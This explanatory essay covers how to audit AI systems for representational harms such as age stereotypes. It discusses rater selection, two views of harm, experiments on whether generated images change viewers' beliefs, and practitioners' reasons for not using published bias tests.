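Human ratings depend on who gives them. Le Jeune and colleagues counted an association as harmful if its median rating was at least 4, and they recruited only people in the UK, 89.9% of them white. They chose one country because they expected raters from different cultures to produce polarised ratings that would obscure the result. They acknowledge that British raters may not recognise stereotypes that matter elsewhere.

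A median can also hide the opinion of the stereotyped group. Each association had about eight raters. If six people under 65 rated a stereotype about older people 2 and two people over 65 rated it 5, the median would be 2, and the study would classify the stereotype as harmless. An auditor should report such disagreement as a finding.

Members of a group can help identify harms to it. *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024) reports that people who looked at Stable Diffusion's pictures of their own gender or nationality felt underrepresented, dissatisfied and angry. The study classifies their experiences as erasure, stereotyping, disparagement and dehumanisation. An outsider might notice a demeaning picture but miss that a whole group was absent. Members of a group don't all agree, though, and a few participants can't speak for everyone.

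Researchers can instead do the rating themselves, as Ambilduke and colleagues did to make sure everyone applied the same definition. They concede that a small team may share blind spots.

An auditor can also consult an inventory of stereotypes, such as SeeGULL, a benchmark that covers a broad range of regions and cultures. If the pattern appears there, that is good evidence that people already hold the belief, but any inventory is incomplete, so its absence is only weak evidence that they don't.

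In the hypothetical audit, the team recruits 60 raters, half of them over 65, and reports the two age groups' answers separately. The team shows raters the definition of the pattern with matched pairs of profiles, and asks whether people believe this about older men and whether the profiles reinforce that belief. Le Jeune and colleagues likewise asked separately whether an association was harmful and whether it was common in real life, since an association can be both.

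### Two views of harm

One view is that a demeaning portrayal is wrong in itself. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) uses a definition of this kind, in which portraying one group less favourably than others is enough to count as harm. On this view, a profile can wrong the older man even if it doesn't change any reader's beliefs.

This view doesn't require proof of consequences, which might take years to appear. But it has trouble explaining why flattering stereotypes do harm, because "kind-hearted" doesn't demean anyone. A defender could say that the profile still treats the man as an example of his age group instead of an individual, but the same is true of "retired", which few people would call harmful.

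The other view is that harm requires an effect on what people believe, feel or do. Corvi and colleagues' definition, the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy, is closer to this view. *Gaps Between Research and Practice* also cites such effects to explain why these harms are worth measuring, so the two views often appear together.

Focusing on effects helps an auditor separate serious cases from trivial ones and explains why the same words can matter more in one place than another. In a cycling club's newsletter, a profile that praises an older man's kindness and omits his skill may do no damage. On a site where mechanics look for work, the same profile could keep him from getting a job. The weakness of this view is that one profile has almost no measurable effect. If the damage comes from millions of outputs by many products, each developer can say that its contribution is negligible.

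### Experiments on beliefs

Some experiments have tested whether generated pictures change what viewers believe. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024), participants saw six generated images, then answered a question about the group shown. In one comparison, some people saw only images of men, while others saw equal numbers of images of women and men generated by a version of the model that the researchers had made more inclusive. Another set of images showed only bearded Middle Eastern men. For each of the four questions, another 135 people answered without seeing any images.

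On all four questions, people who saw the inclusive images gave less biased answers than people who saw none. Telling people that the images came from an AI model rather than an artist made no significant difference, so an "AI-generated" label may offer viewers little protection.

Smith and colleagues cite further user studies, including one by Guilbeault and colleagues, as evidence that images can alter beliefs about how common a group is in real life. This evidence makes an effect on beliefs plausible, but it doesn't establish how large the effect would be for a subtle stereotype. Participants in the experiment with six images answered straight after seeing them, and the difference between all men and half men is much larger than the audit's difference between 18% and 12%. A change in survey answers also doesn't establish that people would make different hiring decisions.

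The closest evidence on written profiles comes from Kervyn and colleagues, who found that people who hear only praise for one quality infer a fault in another. If readers of the older man's profile do the same, praise for his kindness could lower their opinion of his skill. The team could test this by showing people either his profile or the younger man's, without the photo, and asking how well the man it describes could mend a bicycle.

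Until the team has measured the harm, it calls the pattern a stereotype and describes the harm as plausible but unmeasured. It may still change the assistant, because neither view of harm gives a reason to keep the difference and the assistant could praise both men's skill with no loss.

### Why published tests go unused

An auditor who would prefer a ready-made test may find that none fits. In the 12 interviews that Harvey and colleagues conducted in mid-2024, every practitioner had decided against at least one published test because of doubts about its usefulness. The earlier *Gaps Between Research and Practice*, which reports on 12 interviews from the same months, counts the complaints:

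- Eleven practitioners doubted that the tests measured what they were supposed to. One had examined a dataset for gender bias in hate-speech detection and found that many of its examples merely contained words about gender.
- Eleven found the tests too general for their own product, such as a customer-service chat.
- Six distrusted public benchmarks because a model might have seen the questions during training.
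- Three mentioned data licences or security, and two had no time to look for existing tests.
- Two saw less commercial incentive to measure representational harm than other kinds.

The interview sample probably overrepresents people with complaints. Harvey and colleagues sent unsolicited emails to 73 practitioners but interviewed only one of them. They found the other interviewees through personal contacts, social media and referrals.

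Several of the obstacles come from judgements that researchers have not made. One practitioner said that a test produces a number and then asked, "when will this number become problematic?" Nobody can answer that without a standard and a tolerance. Another practitioner's company wanted about 30 cases that must never fail after an update, but it was unclear how to get these from a large benchmark. Some practitioners gave low priority to harms they could not fix.

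Harvey and colleagues recommend that test designers define the concept before measuring it, publish typical scores for comparison, and build tests in parts that others can adapt. The team in the hypothetical audit could publish its matched scenes, its definition of the kindness pattern, the largest gap it will accept, and the reason for that limit. A company with a different assistant could then replace the prompt and keep the rest, but it would need to check that the test still measures the same thing.
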